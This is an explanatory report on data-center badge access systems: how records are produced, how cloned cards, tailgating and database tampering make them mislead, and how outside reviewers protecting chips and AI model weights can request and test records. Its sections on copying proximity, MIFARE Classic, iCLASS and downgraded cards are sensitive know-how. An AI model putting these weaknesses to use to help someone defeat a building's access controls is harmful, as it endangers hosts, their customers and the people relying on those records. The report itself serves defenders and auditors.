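# Badge cloning and database tampering in data-center access control, and what badge records reveal

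## What a badge record says and who relies on it

An electronic access control system unlocks doors for people who carry an accepted card, and it stores a record of each attempt, called a badge record. Data centers use these systems on outer doors, server halls and often the locked cages inside the halls. Each card, or badge, has a number that the system links to a named holder. A badge record typically holds the card number, the door, the time and the result. Badge cloning means making a second card that gives the same number as the first. Database tampering means changing the stored records or the list that links card numbers to people.

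The host is the organisation that runs the building and its access control system. An outside reviewer is someone from a customer, a government or an auditor who checks the host's badge records, usually to learn who could have been near a particular machine at a particular time. The reviewer was not there at the time, and every record came through equipment that the host bought, configured and maintains. The reviewer therefore has to understand how the equipment produces a record before deciding how far to trust it.

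### One card read, from card to database

In an invented example, a technician called Marsh holds a card to the reader beside the east door of Hall 3 at 02:14:09 one night in March. The lock releases and Marsh walks in. The next morning the host's report contains this line: card 40718, Marsh, Hall 3 East, 02:14:09, access granted.

In *The anatomy of an access control reader*, a review from Cardiff University, Jones, Williams and Anthi (2026) describe the equipment between the card and that line. They base their model on direct experience with LenelS2's OnGuard and Software House's C-CURE 9000, which governments and large companies use, and they think it fits most systems on the market.

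The card may be a magnetic stripe card, a radio card or a credential on a phone. It holds a number, and in better designs also a secret that makes copying harder, but it does not determine whether a door opens. The host's badge office can issue, replace or cancel the card, and anyone with the means to copy it can in effect issue another.

The door reader reads the number from the card, sends it on, and then shows the outcome, usually with a light or a beep. Some readers also require a PIN or a fingerprint. An ordinary reader keeps no history for a reviewer to check. Installers and maintenance staff can open the reader and reach the cable behind it, which carries the number using either Wiegand, an older, unencrypted standard, or OSDP (Open Supervised Device Protocol), a newer two-way standard with optional encryption.

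The cable ends at the controller, which decides whether to unlock the door. Makers also call it a panel, an access control unit or an access manager. The controller checks whether the number is on its list, whether that number may open this door at this hour, and whether the holder must also give a second factor such as a PIN. If the checks succeed, the controller switches on a relay, a small electrical switch that releases the lock. The controller also creates the event that will become the badge record.

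For these checks the controller uses a local copy of the database, which it fetches or receives from the central computer. Its answer at 02:14 therefore depends on the copy it held then. Suppose that at 02:10 an administrator gives card 40718 the right to enter Hall 3, and at 02:20 withdraws it. A reviewer who later compares the badge record with the current permissions will find an entry by someone with no right to enter. The explanation should be in the administrator log, a separate record of the changes operators make to the system, if the host kept the log and hands it over.

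Many controllers can also store events in their own memory when the network fails and send them later. That memory is limited, so new events eventually overwrite old ones, but until then it holds a second copy of what the controller reported. Jones and colleagues note that a modern controller sits on the organisation's IT network. Anyone with sufficient access to that network could therefore interfere with the controller, as could anyone with a key to its cupboard.

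The lock releases when the relay switches. It plays no part in the access decision and keeps no record. Many locks also open with a mechanical key, and a magnetic lock opens when it loses power.

The last part of the system is the access server, the central computer that holds cardholders, permissions and stored events in a database. Jones and colleagues call it the "source of truth" for the whole system because it sends its settings to the controllers and collects events from them. It may run on the host's own machines or in the cloud. It commonly has an interface that lets other software, such as a personnel system, add and remove cardholders automatically.

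Administrators work on the access server through a client, a desktop program or web page where they can enter cardholders, set permissions, configure controllers, switch a reader from "card and PIN" to "card only", run reports and manage other administrators. Reports given to outside reviewers usually come from the same client. A database administrator may have even more power, because somebody who can write directly to the database may be able to change a stored event without the access control software adding anything to its administrator log.

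### From a card number to a person

The controller received the number 40718 on the Hall 3 East connection, found it on its list and released the lock. Nothing in this chain observed Marsh. The name in the invented record is inferred from the access server's own list. Jones and colleagues stress that a card number and a cardholder are not necessarily equivalent, and they point to the unanswered question of how the system knows that the number came "from a card presented by the cardholder".

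A second factor makes a badge record stronger evidence of who was at the door, but not proof. Coworkers can share a PIN as easily as a card. A fingerprint is harder to lend, but in the sequence that Jones and colleagues describe, a biometric reader checks the finger first and then sends an identifier to the controller over a cable. The controller acts on the identifier it receives, so anyone who can send one over that cable from another device can bypass the fingerprint check.

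The fields of a badge record have different origins, and so they can go wrong separately. The table uses the invented record.

| Field | Invented value | Where the value comes from | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 40718 | The reader sends it to the controller | Somebody copies or borrows the card, or feeds its number into the cable |
| Holder | Marsh | The access server looks up the card number | An administrator assigns the card to another person |
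| Door | Hall 3 East | The controller's settings give each reader connection a door name | An installer swaps two cables, or an administrator swaps two names |
| Time | 02:14:09 | Usually the controller's clock | The clock drifts, or somebody resets it |
| Result | Access granted | The controller's decision, made from its local copy of the permissions | An administrator changes the permissions for a few minutes |

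The holder field may name someone who did not have the card at the time of the event. Some systems store the name with the event, while others look it up when somebody runs the report. If the system looks it up, giving card 40718 to a new employee in June can put that employee's name on an entry from March, even if no one intended to deceive.

### What the door adds

"Access granted" means that the controller released the lock. Marsh might have turned away without opening the door, or held it open for two other people. The controller needs a separate door-position contact to detect whether the door is open. This is usually a magnet on the door and a switch on the frame that changes state when the two move apart. Some systems combine the two signals to show whether the door opened after a grant.

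The contact also makes two alarms possible. The controller raises "door forced" when the door opens and the controller has received no signal that it was about to open. Prying the door open with a crowbar triggers this alarm, and in most installations so does using a mechanical key. The controller raises "door held" when the door stays open longer than a limit set by the host, often because somebody has propped it open for a delivery. The host can usually switch off either alarm for a given door, so a reviewer who hasn't seen the settings can conclude little from a lack of alarms.

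Neither alarm counts people. If two technicians go through on one unlock and the door closes promptly, the contact registers one normal opening.

Many doors have a reader only on the outside. People leave by pressing an exit button, which Jones and colleagues describe as the way to unlock such a door from the inside. The button sends no card number, so badge records for that door can show when Marsh arrived but not when Marsh left. A reviewer who wants to know how long somebody spent beside a rack needs another source. Pressing the button also signals to the controller that the door is about to open, which prevents a "door forced" alarm. A person already inside can therefore let in a visitor who has no card. Depending on its settings, the system may or may not record that the button was pressed.

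A command sent over the network can also release the lock. Guards do this from a control room, and security researchers have found ways to do it without permission in products made by dormakaba.

### Four ways a record can mislead

It helps to sort the possible errors by what is wrong with the record, because very different attacks can produce the same error.

The most common worry is that one person went through the door and the record names another. This can happen when an intruder clones a card, when a cardholder lends one to a friend, or when an intruder captures a card's number on the reader's cable and sends it again later. In each case the system works as designed, because it receives a valid number and opens the door. Jones and colleagues likewise note that a copied credential lets an intruder pass as the legitimate cardholder. They add that many systems installed in the last decade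 may not have allowed for newer threats or had regular security assessments, and that many systems in use today remain vulnerable as a result. Their paper draws on earlier research and an industry veteran's practical experience, but it does not count how many buildings are exposed, so a reviewer cannot use it to estimate a probability for a particular host.

A missing event is an entry for which no badge record exists. The usual cause is tailgating, which means passing through a door on another person's unlock, with or without that person's consent. An entry can also go unrecorded when someone presses the exit button to let a visitor in or opens the door with a mechanical key. In other cases, a record may have existed until a controller lost it in a network failure or an administrator deleted it. A reviewer who finds no record at the relevant time cannot tell from that absence which of these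 happened, or whether anyone entered at all.

An invented event is a record of a passage that never took place. Somebody might add a row to the database, or send the access server a false message that appears to come from a controller. The motive could be an alibi, such as showing Marsh in Hall 3 when Marsh was somewhere else. A host that has promised a customer two inspections a day might also invent records for inspections it missed. If an intruder feeds Marsh's number into the cable and then walks through the door, that is a wrong-person record instead, because someone did go in.

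An altered event is an accurate record that someone later changed. They may have changed the time, the door, the card number or the result. They may also have changed the table that links card numbers to holders, where a single edit can make every record for a card appear to belong to a different person. Altering a record can be more useful to a wrongdoer than deleting it because the total number of events stays the same.

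The four can occur together. In another invented case, an employee enters on a cloned card, and a friend with database access then changes the time of the entry to an hour when the real cardholder was on shift. The record now has the wrong person and the wrong time, and the false time hides the off-shift entry that might have exposed the cloned card.

### Internal trace, comparative trace, no trace

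Whether a reviewer can discover any of this depends on where the signs are. An internal trace is a sign of an attack visible in the badge records alone. Suppose that card 40718 opens Hall 3 at 02:14 and opens a door in another city at 02:20. One person cannot have done both, and the reviewer needs nothing but the records to see it. (A badly set clock could also be the reason, so a trace is grounds for a question and does not settle the answer.)

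A comparative trace is a sign visible only when someone compares the badge records with another source. If a colleague borrows Marsh's card during Marsh's normal shift, the record looks ordinary, but the camera above the door may show a different face. Other sources include the administrator log, the events still in a controller's memory, the staff rota and the work order that should explain the visit.

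An attack leaves no trace if it would not appear in the badge records or any other source the reviewer could obtain. The simplest case is a tailgater who enters through a door without a camera and touches nothing that keeps a log.

These ratings apply to an attack in a particular building, and they can get worse over time. If the host deletes camera footage after 30 days and the reviewer asks for it on day 31, an attack that had a comparative trace now has none. Internal traces last only as long as the records do. Anyone who can edit the database can delete the read in the other city, which removes the evidence of an impossible journey. A clean set of badge records is therefore much weaker evidence than it may seem. It rules out careless attacks by people who could not edit the records, but most other attacks remain possible.

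### Why outsiders depend on these records

Companies often train AI models in data centers that somebody else runs. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sit on drives there, and anyone who copies them has the model. A government that allows the export of advanced AI chips to a foreign data center wants to know that the chips stay there and that nobody tampers with them. Some ways of stealing weights, or of removing or tampering with chips, require a person at the rack, and neither the customer nor the government can normally post its own guard at every door. Badge records are the routine evidence of who could have reached the rack. The host that runs the data center supplies these records, and it could lose a contract or a licence if they look bad.

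The United States wrote security duties for data centers into its export rules but never enforced them. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, opened its Validated End User (VEU) programme to data centers. The programme lets an approved operator receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) listed what the government might ask for in return, including on-site reviews and commitments to extensive physical security.

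The detailed requirements followed in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. BIS's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* required security controls consistent with FedRAMP High, the US government's most demanding standard for cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. Operators had to keep all records related to the conditions for five years and produce them when BIS asked. They also had to vet everyone with unescorted access, run an insider-threat programme, and maintain either a round-the-clock guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

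The guidelines do not mention badge records. The five-year duty could plausibly have covered them, since without some record of who used the doors, an operator would struggle to show that only vetted people had moved about unescorted. But that is an inference, and an operator could have read the duty more narrowly. The right to demand records belonged to BIS, so it would not have helped a customer. The yearly attestation concerned whether the operator had the required controls in place. An assessor can find a logging system in good order in May without learning whether a particular record from March is true.

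These duties were never enforced. The paragraphs on baseline security, AI-specific cybersecurity and personnel were due to take effect on 15 January 2026, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. BIS announced on 13 May 2025, eight months before that date, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidelines were still in the published regulations in August 2026, where a reader could easily have mistaken them for an enforced requirement.

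In July 2026 BIS took a different approach for the United Arab Emirates by naming trusted recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* gives licence-free access to advanced chips to UAE government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The approval of the two Emirati companies expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The rule does not require anyone to keep or disclose physical access records. Its record-keeping provisions cover shipments and the conditions of a licence exception. It mentions security equipment, such as thermal imaging cameras, only as something the American companies may import for their data centers.

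Physical security is still part of the arrangements. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), reports that certain UAE companies have built compliance frameworks to meet enhanced US physical security requirements that came with earlier authorisations. It expects these to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region. Whether they include badge records would depend on the terms of each authorisation. A general standard looks unlikely for now, since Morgan Lewis also reports that the responsible under secretary told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to replace the AI Diffusion Rule.

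BIS formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule with a new rule filed on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) rescinds the regulations implementing the Diffusion Rule, which it notes "has never been enforced". Broadly, it requires exporters and data centers to get a licence where advanced chips will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, in other countries under a US arms embargo or in Macau, and to investigate who owns their customers. BIS's summary of the changes includes no duty to record who enters a data center. This omission fits the rule's purpose, because customers who rent computing power over the internet don't enter the building.

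It is unclear how much of the VEU programme for data centers remains. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, describes the November rule as removing "most of" the AI Diffusion Rule. Gayed's *Commerce Just Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule* (2026) lists the data-center VEU framework among the deletions, but it is an investment newsletter and a weak authority on law. The programme also predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so the repeal of that rule does not necessarily end it. A reviewer should check the current text of part 748 of the export regulations before citing the guidelines to a host. To get access to the badge records, a customer will need a clause in its contract with the host, and a government will need a condition in the authorisation it grants.

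## Which records to request and how to collect them

If a contract promises only "badge records", the host can comply with a two-page report of names, doors and times, which is too little to test anything. A reviewer will get more useful evidence by first learning how the installation works, then requesting specific records and watching the host extract them.

Before making any of these requests, the reviewer should ask the host in writing, on the first day, to stop deleting anything from the period in question. Controllers overwrite their oldest events, and hosts delete camera footage on a schedule.

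### Learning the installation

The equipment determines which attacks are possible, and so which tests are worth the time. The reviewer should find out:

- which types of card the host issues and which types the readers accept. A host that has bought cards that are harder to copy may have left its readers accepting the old ones too.
- which readers ask for a PIN or fingerprint as well as a card, and at what hours
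- whether each reader's cable uses Wiegand or OSDP and, if OSDP, whether the host has turned encryption on
- the model and software version of every controller, and the version of the access server software, so that the reviewer can look up published flaws
- which doors have a position contact, an exit reader or an exit button, and which alarms the host has switched off

The PACS Modernization Working Group's *Security Control Overlay of Special Publication 800-53 Revision 5* (2020), US government guidance for access control systems in federal buildings, covers much of this inventory. Under the overlay, agencies should periodically check their systems against a documented baseline that includes software versions, the firmware of every networked device and each device's physical location. A private host doesn't have to follow the overlay, but without such a baseline it probably can't tell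 which of its controllers have a known flaw.

The reviewer should ask for the system's settings as well as its product names. The PACS Modernization Working Group, citing a government audit, says federal agencies have widely misconfigured even products from the official approved list. The reviewer should look at the settings on screen and then check a few of them at the doors. For example, if the settings require a PIN at Hall 3 East, a card used without a PIN should not open the door.

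During the walk, the reviewer can also learn how the host numbers its cards. The number printed on a card may differ from the number the reader sends, and the access server may store a third version. A reviewer who doesn't know how the host converts between them may search for the wrong number and find nothing.

### What to ask for

| Request | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Every raw event, from every door, for the whole period | Putting events in order and following one card through the building |
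| Denied reads, with the reason for each | Finding attempts with cancelled or unknown cards, or at doors the holder had no right to open |
| Door alarms and exit-button events, with each door's alarm settings | Telling a quiet door from a door whose alarms are off |
| Times when each controller was offline or restarted | Telling an hour without visitors from an hour when events could not reach the access server |
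| The cardholder table, with its history | Finding out who held a card on the date of the event |
| The administrator log | Seeing who changed permissions, reader settings, clocks or card assignments |
| Card issue, return and loss records, including temporary and spare cards | Checking the cardholder table against a source outside the access server |
| The register of mechanical keys | Listing people who could enter without a badge record |
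| Visitor records | Naming people who came in under escort without using a card |
| Retention settings for each kind of record | Judging whether a missing record should still exist |

Most of the electronic records requested here are on the PACS Modernization Working Group's list of events that an access control system should log, which the reviewer can cite if a host objects that some are unusual. The list includes denials with the specific reason, changes to the factors a reader requires, time changes, firmware updates, administrator actions, and doors opened through software by someone who is not a cardholder. Under the overlay, controllers that lose contact with the access server should also keep working without losing events for a period that each agency sets. The reviewer should ask what that period is for the host's controllers, because a longer outage could explain a gap in the records.

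The raw events are the most important records to request. In an invented example, the host's summary for Hall 3 East on the night of 9 March lists only one entry, for Marsh at 01:32. The raw events for the same door and night are below.

| Time | Card number | Event | Created by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:30:44 | 40718 | Denied, wrong PIN | Controller |
| 01:30:58 | 40718 | Denied, wrong PIN | Controller |
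| 01:31:40 | none | Reader changed to card only | Access server |
| 01:32:06 | 40718 | Granted | Controller |
| 01:32:51 | none | Door held open | Controller |
| 01:40:00 | none | Controller offline | Access server |
| 03:05:12 | none | Controller online | Access server |

Somebody with card 40718 entered the wrong PIN twice. Within a minute, somebody with an administrator's login removed the PIN requirement. The door then stayed open long enough for several people to pass. Eight minutes after the entry, the controller lost contact for 85 minutes, and no stored events arrived when it reconnected. This may all be innocent. Marsh may have forgotten the PIN, got help from a guard and wheeled in a trolley, and the network may have failed on a quiet night. The summary is accurate, but a reviewer who had only the summary would have no reason to ask about these events.

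The export should cover the whole building, even if the reviewer cares about only one hall. Many databases number events in sequence across all doors, so an export from one door will have many innocent gaps in its numbering. A gap in a complete export is at least worth asking about.

Hosts may also withhold names on privacy grounds, and sometimes they are legally required to limit what they share. The reviewer can usually accept a code in place of each name, provided that each person always has the same code and the records still include card numbers. The reviewer can then ask for the few names that turn out to matter.

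### Watching the export and keeping the file

A host's administrator will normally run the export, since few hosts will give an outsider a login. A reviewer who could change the database would also become a suspect if something in it later looked wrong. The reviewer should sit beside the administrator or watch by screen share. It helps if the reviewer chooses the dates on the spot and adds an ordinary week that nobody has discussed, so that the host can't prepare only the period under review.

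The export filter is the main thing to watch. By default, it may leave out denied reads, deleted cardholders or particular doors, and nothing in the exported file shows that they are missing. The reviewer should record the filter settings, the account that ran the export and the number of rows on screen, then check that the file has the same number of rows.

According to Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report*, an audit of 18 data centers in Düsseldorf and Frankfurt for 2023, the audit firm Schellman obtained system-generated lists wherever possible before choosing samples. Schellman also checked whether certain reports, lists and queries were accurate and complete.

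Watching the export rules out one easy form of tampering, editing the file before it is delivered, but it does not reveal earlier changes to the database. To detect those, the reviewer needs a second copy of the events, such as the one in the controllers' memory.

As soon as the file arrives, the reviewer should compute its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one character of the file changes. If the host and the reviewer both record the hash that day, neither can later alter the file and pass it off as the original. The hash does not show what happened to the records before they were exported.

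The reviewer should then put the original away and work on a copy. This is partly because spreadsheet programs can damage data when they open it, for instance by removing the zeros at the start of card numbers or rearranging dates. An untouched original also allows a useful check later. If the host exports the same period again in six months, the reviewer can compare the two files row by row and ask about every difference. (Comparing only the hashes would not work, because a new export date at the top of the file is enough to change the hash.)

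### Clocks and time zones

The access server and the cameras have their own clocks, and each controller may have one too. The PACS Modernization Working Group wants the clocks in field devices synchronised with the access control software, with allowance for devices in other time zones. A reviewer should still measure the error. If the reviewer holds a card to a reader at 10:15:00 by an independent clock and the event is recorded at 10:11:20, that controller's clock is 3 minutes 40 seconds slow, and every comparison with another source has to allow for the difference.

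This measurement gives the clock error only for the day of the visit. To estimate the error on an earlier date, the reviewer needs the record of clock corrections since then, which is one reason to ask for time changes in the administrator log. Some systems store two times for each event, one from the controller and one from the access server when it receives the event. The two times normally differ by about a second. A long gap suggests that the controller was offline and sent the event later, or that one of the clocks was wrong.

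The export should include its time zone and ideally use UTC throughout. In Frankfurt, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 happens twice on the night the clocks go back, so an event marked 02:30 local time could belong to either hour, and a technician can appear to leave before arriving.

### What security standards require

Hosts often answer questions about badge records by pointing to a certificate or an audit report. Many US requirements come from *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue of security measures from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three of its controls directly concern records of physical access.

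PE-3, on physical access control, requires an organisation to keep access logs for the entry and exit points it selects. The logs can be "procedural, automated, or some combination thereof", so a paper sheet at a guard's desk could qualify. PE-3 also requires an inventory of physical access devices, which include keys and card readers.

PE-6, on monitoring, requires the organisation to review physical access logs at an interval it chooses and after events it defines. A reviewer can look for NIST's examples of suspicious activity, which include entries outside working hours, repeated visits to areas a person does not normally use, unusually long stays and entries out of sequence.

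PE-8 requires the organisation to keep visitor records for a period it chooses, review them and report anomalies. According to NIST, these records include the visitor's name, organisation and signature, the form of identification, the purpose of the visit, the person visited, and the times of entry and departure. If a door has no exit reader, the departure time may be the only written evidence of how long a visitor stayed.

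An organisation can therefore comply with all three controls while reviewing its logs rarely and discarding visitor records quickly. FedRAMP has at some point set firmer numbers. Cloudaware's *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access (L)(M)(H)*, a software vendor's copy of the FedRAMP requirements, specifies log reviews at least monthly. Its *PE-8 Visitor Access Records (L)(M)(H)* specifies monthly reviews of visitor records and retention for at least a year. But FedRAMP's own *Physical and Environmental Protection (PE)*, based on a May 2026 version of the catalogue, states that FedRAMP assigns no values to any of the three controls. It is unclear when or why FedRAMP dropped the numbers, since it proposed no changes to this family of controls when it consulted on its 2026 rules. A reviewer should ask for the intervals in the host's own security plan, and then for evidence that the reviews took place.

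### What an audit samples

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, and a Type 2 report covers how those controls worked over a period. For the physical access criterion in Digital Realty's Type 2 report, Schellman's staff observed the access control system at each site, including two-factor entry, visitor logs and whether people wore badges. They inspected the approvals for a sample of people who had received access, and checked for a sample of departed staff that Digital Realty had withdrawn access within one business day. They also looked at the annual review of who could enter customers' suites, the return of visitors' badges, the cameras, and the retention of footage for at least 90 days or the legal maximum. They noted no exceptions in these tests.

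These checks are worthwhile, but they mostly concern who had permission to enter and would not reveal a copied card or a missing record. Schellman also checked that only authorised people had administrator accounts on a sample of systems, with help from Digital Realty's own director of global operations compliance. That is reasonable in an ordinary audit, but it is weak evidence if the reviewer suspects the host's management, which might have authorised the person who changed the records.

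A customer's own audit may not include the data center's badge records. *SOC 2 Physical Security in a Remote-First World*, a guide from the audit firm Linford & Co, lists badge logs and visitor logs among the key evidence for a company that runs its own building. For a company that rents space in a data center, the list starts with the data center's SOC 2 report, so the customer's auditor can rely on the data center's auditor without seeing a badge record.

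Access records may be difficult to get after a customer moves in. Digital Realty says it does not report access logs to customers unless an investigation requires it. It also says it agrees on a custom reporting package with each customer before move-in, and that the package can include access events. The best time to request regular raw exports is while negotiating that package.

ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, includes controls on physical entry and on monitoring premises. A certificate shows that an accredited body examined the host's management system, usually by sampling. The standard does not set how many badge records the auditor must test, so a reviewer who wants to rely on the certificate should ask what the auditor examined.

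A dishonest host can undermine all of these audits by deleting records. An auditor who picks 40 badge records and finds the paperwork behind each has tested only whether the surviving records are genuine, because a deleted record can't be in the sample. To find missing records, someone has to start with a physical entry known to have happened and look for its record.

### Test passages

The reviewer can create such entries through test passages. The reviewer or a helper goes through a door with a known card and privately notes the card, the door, the exact time and whether the lock released. Some weeks later, the reviewer requests the raw events and looks for each passage. The delay allows time for events from an offline controller to arrive and for anyone who deletes records to do so.

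Some tests should cover events other than going through a door. The reviewer can present a cancelled card, enter a wrong PIN or hold a door open past its limit, and check whether the right event appears. After going through a door normally, the reviewer can check the recorded door and time as well as whether a record exists, because either detail may be wrong.

Suppose the system loses a fraction f of all events, blindly, with the same chance for each. A single passage survives with probability 1 − f, and n passages all survive with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that at least one is missing is therefore:

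1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5% of events are missing from the records, a reviewer who makes 60 test passages has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing event. The same chance requires 299 passages if 1% of events are missing, and about 3,000 if one in a thousand is.

The formula assumes that losses are spread evenly, but losses from real faults often aren't. One controller might lose its events every Sunday night when the host restarts it, and 60 passages on weekday afternoons would not reveal this. The passages should cover different controllers, hours and days, especially the doors and hours that matter most.

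The method fails if the host can recognise the reviewer's test passages and keep their records. This is easy when the reviewer uses a visitor card on an announced visit. The host could then delete half of all events, and the reviewer would still find every test passage. If the host can recognise 50 of the 60 test passages, only the other ten can reveal deletions, and the chance of detecting a random 5% loss falls to about 40%.

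The best defence is to use people the host has no reason to notice. A customer's technicians already visit the customer's racks, and they can note their entries for the reviewer without telling the host, so the host doesn't know which ordinary entries the reviewer will check.

Even then, a host can delete only the records it needs to hide. Suppose a building produces 200,000 events a month and the host removes three, all belonging to one intruder. Running 60 secret test passages that month would not reveal the deletion, because none of the missing records would be from a test. Even if the host had removed three records at random, the chance of any being from a test would be less than one in a thousand.

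## Testing for cloned cards

Test passages can reveal missing records, but a cloned card produces a complete, correctly stored record that names the wrong person. Jones and colleagues note that a card reader cannot distinguish a genuine card from a copy or a device that imitates the card.

A reviewer can still find out how hard the host's cards are to copy, and use that to judge how seriously to take the possibility of cloning. The reviewer can also search the badge records for a card that seems to have been in two places at once.

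### Why some cards are easy to copy

A 125 kHz proximity card draws power from the reader's radio field and repeatedly sends the same number while in range. It holds no secret, so anyone who reads the number once can copy it to a blank card. The weakness has been public since 2007, when the research firm IOActive withdrew a conference talk on cloning these cards after HID, their largest maker, asked it to. In *Unlocking doors from half a continent away*, Haskins and Stevado (2023) found a cloning device on sale at Amazon for $41.50.

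Two cards can share a number even if neither is a copy. In the most common format, a card holds a facility code and a card number. Jones and colleagues report that suppliers will make cards with whatever codes a customer orders, without checking whether they have already issued the same codes.

MIFARE Classic, released in 1994, was meant to prevent copying. The card releases its data only after it and the reader have shown they hold the same key. The maker, now called NXP, kept the cipher secret, but researchers worked it out by examining the chip and had practical cloning attacks by 2008. Garcia et al. (2008) cited NXP's figure of about 200 million Classic cards in use, or about 85% of the contactless smart card market.

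Other companies make compatible chips, some of which resisted the known attacks for a while. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, examined one that Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics released in 2020 and found a hardware backdoor. Every chip of that model has the same backdoor key, and anyone who knows it can recover all the other keys on a card within minutes, even if the host gave each card different ones. Older Fudan chips have a similar backdoor, as do some old NXP and Infineon chips. Teuwen's employer, Quarkslab (2024), found the Fudan chips in hotels in the United States, Europe and India, and thinks many buyers don't know they have them. Replacing the chips with genuine ones would not solve the problem, because an intruder with access to the reader can break any MIFARE Classic card.

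HID's iCLASS cards, introduced in 2002, had a different weakness. Each card had its own key, but HID derived all the standard ones from a single master key that was also stored in every standard reader. In 2010 a researcher extracted that master key from a reader's software, which exposed standard cards everywhere. HID also offered customers their own keys, but researchers later found attacks on those cards too. HID had released an improved version, iCLASS SE, by 2012.

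DESFire, another NXP card, has proved harder to clone. In 2011 researchers recovered the key of a first-generation card by measuring small changes in its power consumption, which took specialist equipment and many measurements. NXP had already added countermeasures in the next generation, EV1, and followed it with EV2 in 2016 and EV3 in 2020. *MIFARE DESFire in Practice*, a 2026 survey of published attacks by Přeučil, Oswald and Novotný, concludes that nobody can currently clone a card from EV1 onwards if it uses encryption. One study found a statistical bias in the random numbers that EV1 cards generate, but no one has turned it into an attack.

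### How good cards fail

Encryption protects a card only if the reader uses it. Some sites set their readers to check only the card's serial number, which a card ordinarily gives to any reader before authentication. The security firm Synacktiv (2025) lists exploiting this among the known attacks on DESFire but stresses that it is not a flaw in the card's protocol. Such a site gets little more protection from DESFire than from a 125 kHz card.

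Poor key handling comes up more often in the survey by Přeučil and colleagues. A New Zealand company had put a master key in its readers' software, much as HID had. The German maker Telenot generated keys from predictable numbers, and researchers needed about three minutes to make a working fake card. In 2024, Přeučil and colleagues also evaluated a Czech system that used the same keys for every card at a site. The stored credentials differed by only a few bytes between people, so an intruder with the key would have had little left to guess to impersonate someone else.

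Many sites never set their own keys. The security testers Pen Test Partners say most systems come with default keys, which can undermine even Seos, HID's current card. According to Haskins and Stevado, any Seos reader with HID's standard keys can read any Seos card with those keys, anywhere in the world. Pen Test Partners consider cloning impractical where a site has its own key.

Disclosures in 2024 made this dependence on standard keys more worrying. In February, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned in *HID Global Encoders* that encoders, the devices that program cards, could expose secret keys while preparing configuration cards, which installers use to change a reader's settings. An intruder with those keys could make false credentials. CISA's companion notice, *HID Global Reader Configuration Cards*, warned that an intruder could also read keys from the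 configuration cards themselves. In August, DEF CON's *High Intensity Deconstruction* (2024), a talk at a hacker conference, described how researchers had reverse-engineered the hardware and software that protect iCLASS SE.

CISA rated the encoder attack as highly complex and knew of no public exploitation. The intruder has to get physically close to a configuration card, so a site that has its own keys and locks those cards away is much better protected. HID advised customers on standard keys to consider changing them and promised a free upgrade to site-specific keys. A reviewer should ask whether the host has its own keys, when it last changed them and who has access to the configuration cards.

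Research since then has not produced a general method of cloning Seos or DESFire EV3. *Dismantling the SEOS Protocol*, a 2025 Black Hat Asia talk, presented the first open-source implementation of the Seos protocol, which makes the card easier to study but does not reveal a site's keys. *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!* (Nye, Teuwen and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on two cheaper NXP cards used especially in hotels, the Ultralight C and Ultralight AES. In some real Ultralight C installations, the attack cut the number of possible keys from 2^112 to 2^28, or about 270 million, which a computer can search. The Ultralight AES can have a similar weakness, depending on its settings, so the word "AES" in a host's description of its cards is not enough to show that they resist cloning.

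Less is known about credentials on phones. Jones and colleagues found that none of the five manufacturers whose products they looked at had published technical details, so they leave open whether an intruder could imitate a phone credential. The lack of published cloning attacks may only mean that few outsiders have been able to examine how these products work.

### Old cards at new readers

A site that issues secure cards can lose most of the benefit if its readers still accept insecure ones. This often starts with a sensible changeover plan. *Safeguarding Against Legacy Technology* (2024), a paper from the security installer Pavion, explains that a host can put its existing card data on new Seos or DESFire cards without adding everyone to the controllers again. The readers accept both types during the changeover, and the host should then turn the old type off.

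If the host leaves its readers set to accept older cards, an intruder doesn't need to clone the Seos card. The intruder can copy its data onto an older type of card that has no secret. This downgrade attack works because the reader passes on the same number from either card. A clone made years ago may also keep working after the cardholder receives a new card, because the new card has the old number.

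The trade publication IPVM's *HID Standard Profile Makes 13.56 MHz SE / Seos As Vulnerable* (2023) reported that downgrade attacks worked on most HID readers and that at least three suppliers, one of them a mail-in service, had offered copies made this way. HID replied that it knew of "no security incidents" involving the attack and recommended disabling old card types.

Old cards are still common. Security Buyer's *New State of Physical Access Control Report from HID* describes a survey of over 1,200 security professionals conducted between November 2023 and January 2024. The shares in the table are from Campus ID News's report on the survey.

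| Card type | What an intruder needs to copy it | Organisations using or supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic stripe | One swipe through a card reader | Nearly 30% |
| 125 kHz proximity | One reading at close range | One in three |
| MIFARE Classic | Often a few minutes with the card | 19% |
| iCLASS, first generation | A key that researchers extracted years ago, for standard cards | 15% |
| DESFire EV1 to EV3 | The site's secret keys, if the site uses encryption | 16% |
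| Seos | The secret keys, which may be HID's standard ones | 18% |

The survey covered many industries, and data centers may well do better than average. Phones have not replaced cards. International Security Journal's *HID reveals its 2026 State of Security and Identity Report* reports that 84% of end users in HID's later survey kept physical cards alongside phone credentials.

Badge records usually don't include the type of card. That information would help a reviewer, because a 125 kHz read from someone who holds only a Seos card would be a strong sign of cloning. The standard Wiegand message has room only for a facility code, a card number and two check bits, so the card type never reaches the controller. It is unclear whether any access control product stores the type by default, so the reviewer should ask the host and then compare the raw events from an old card and a new one.

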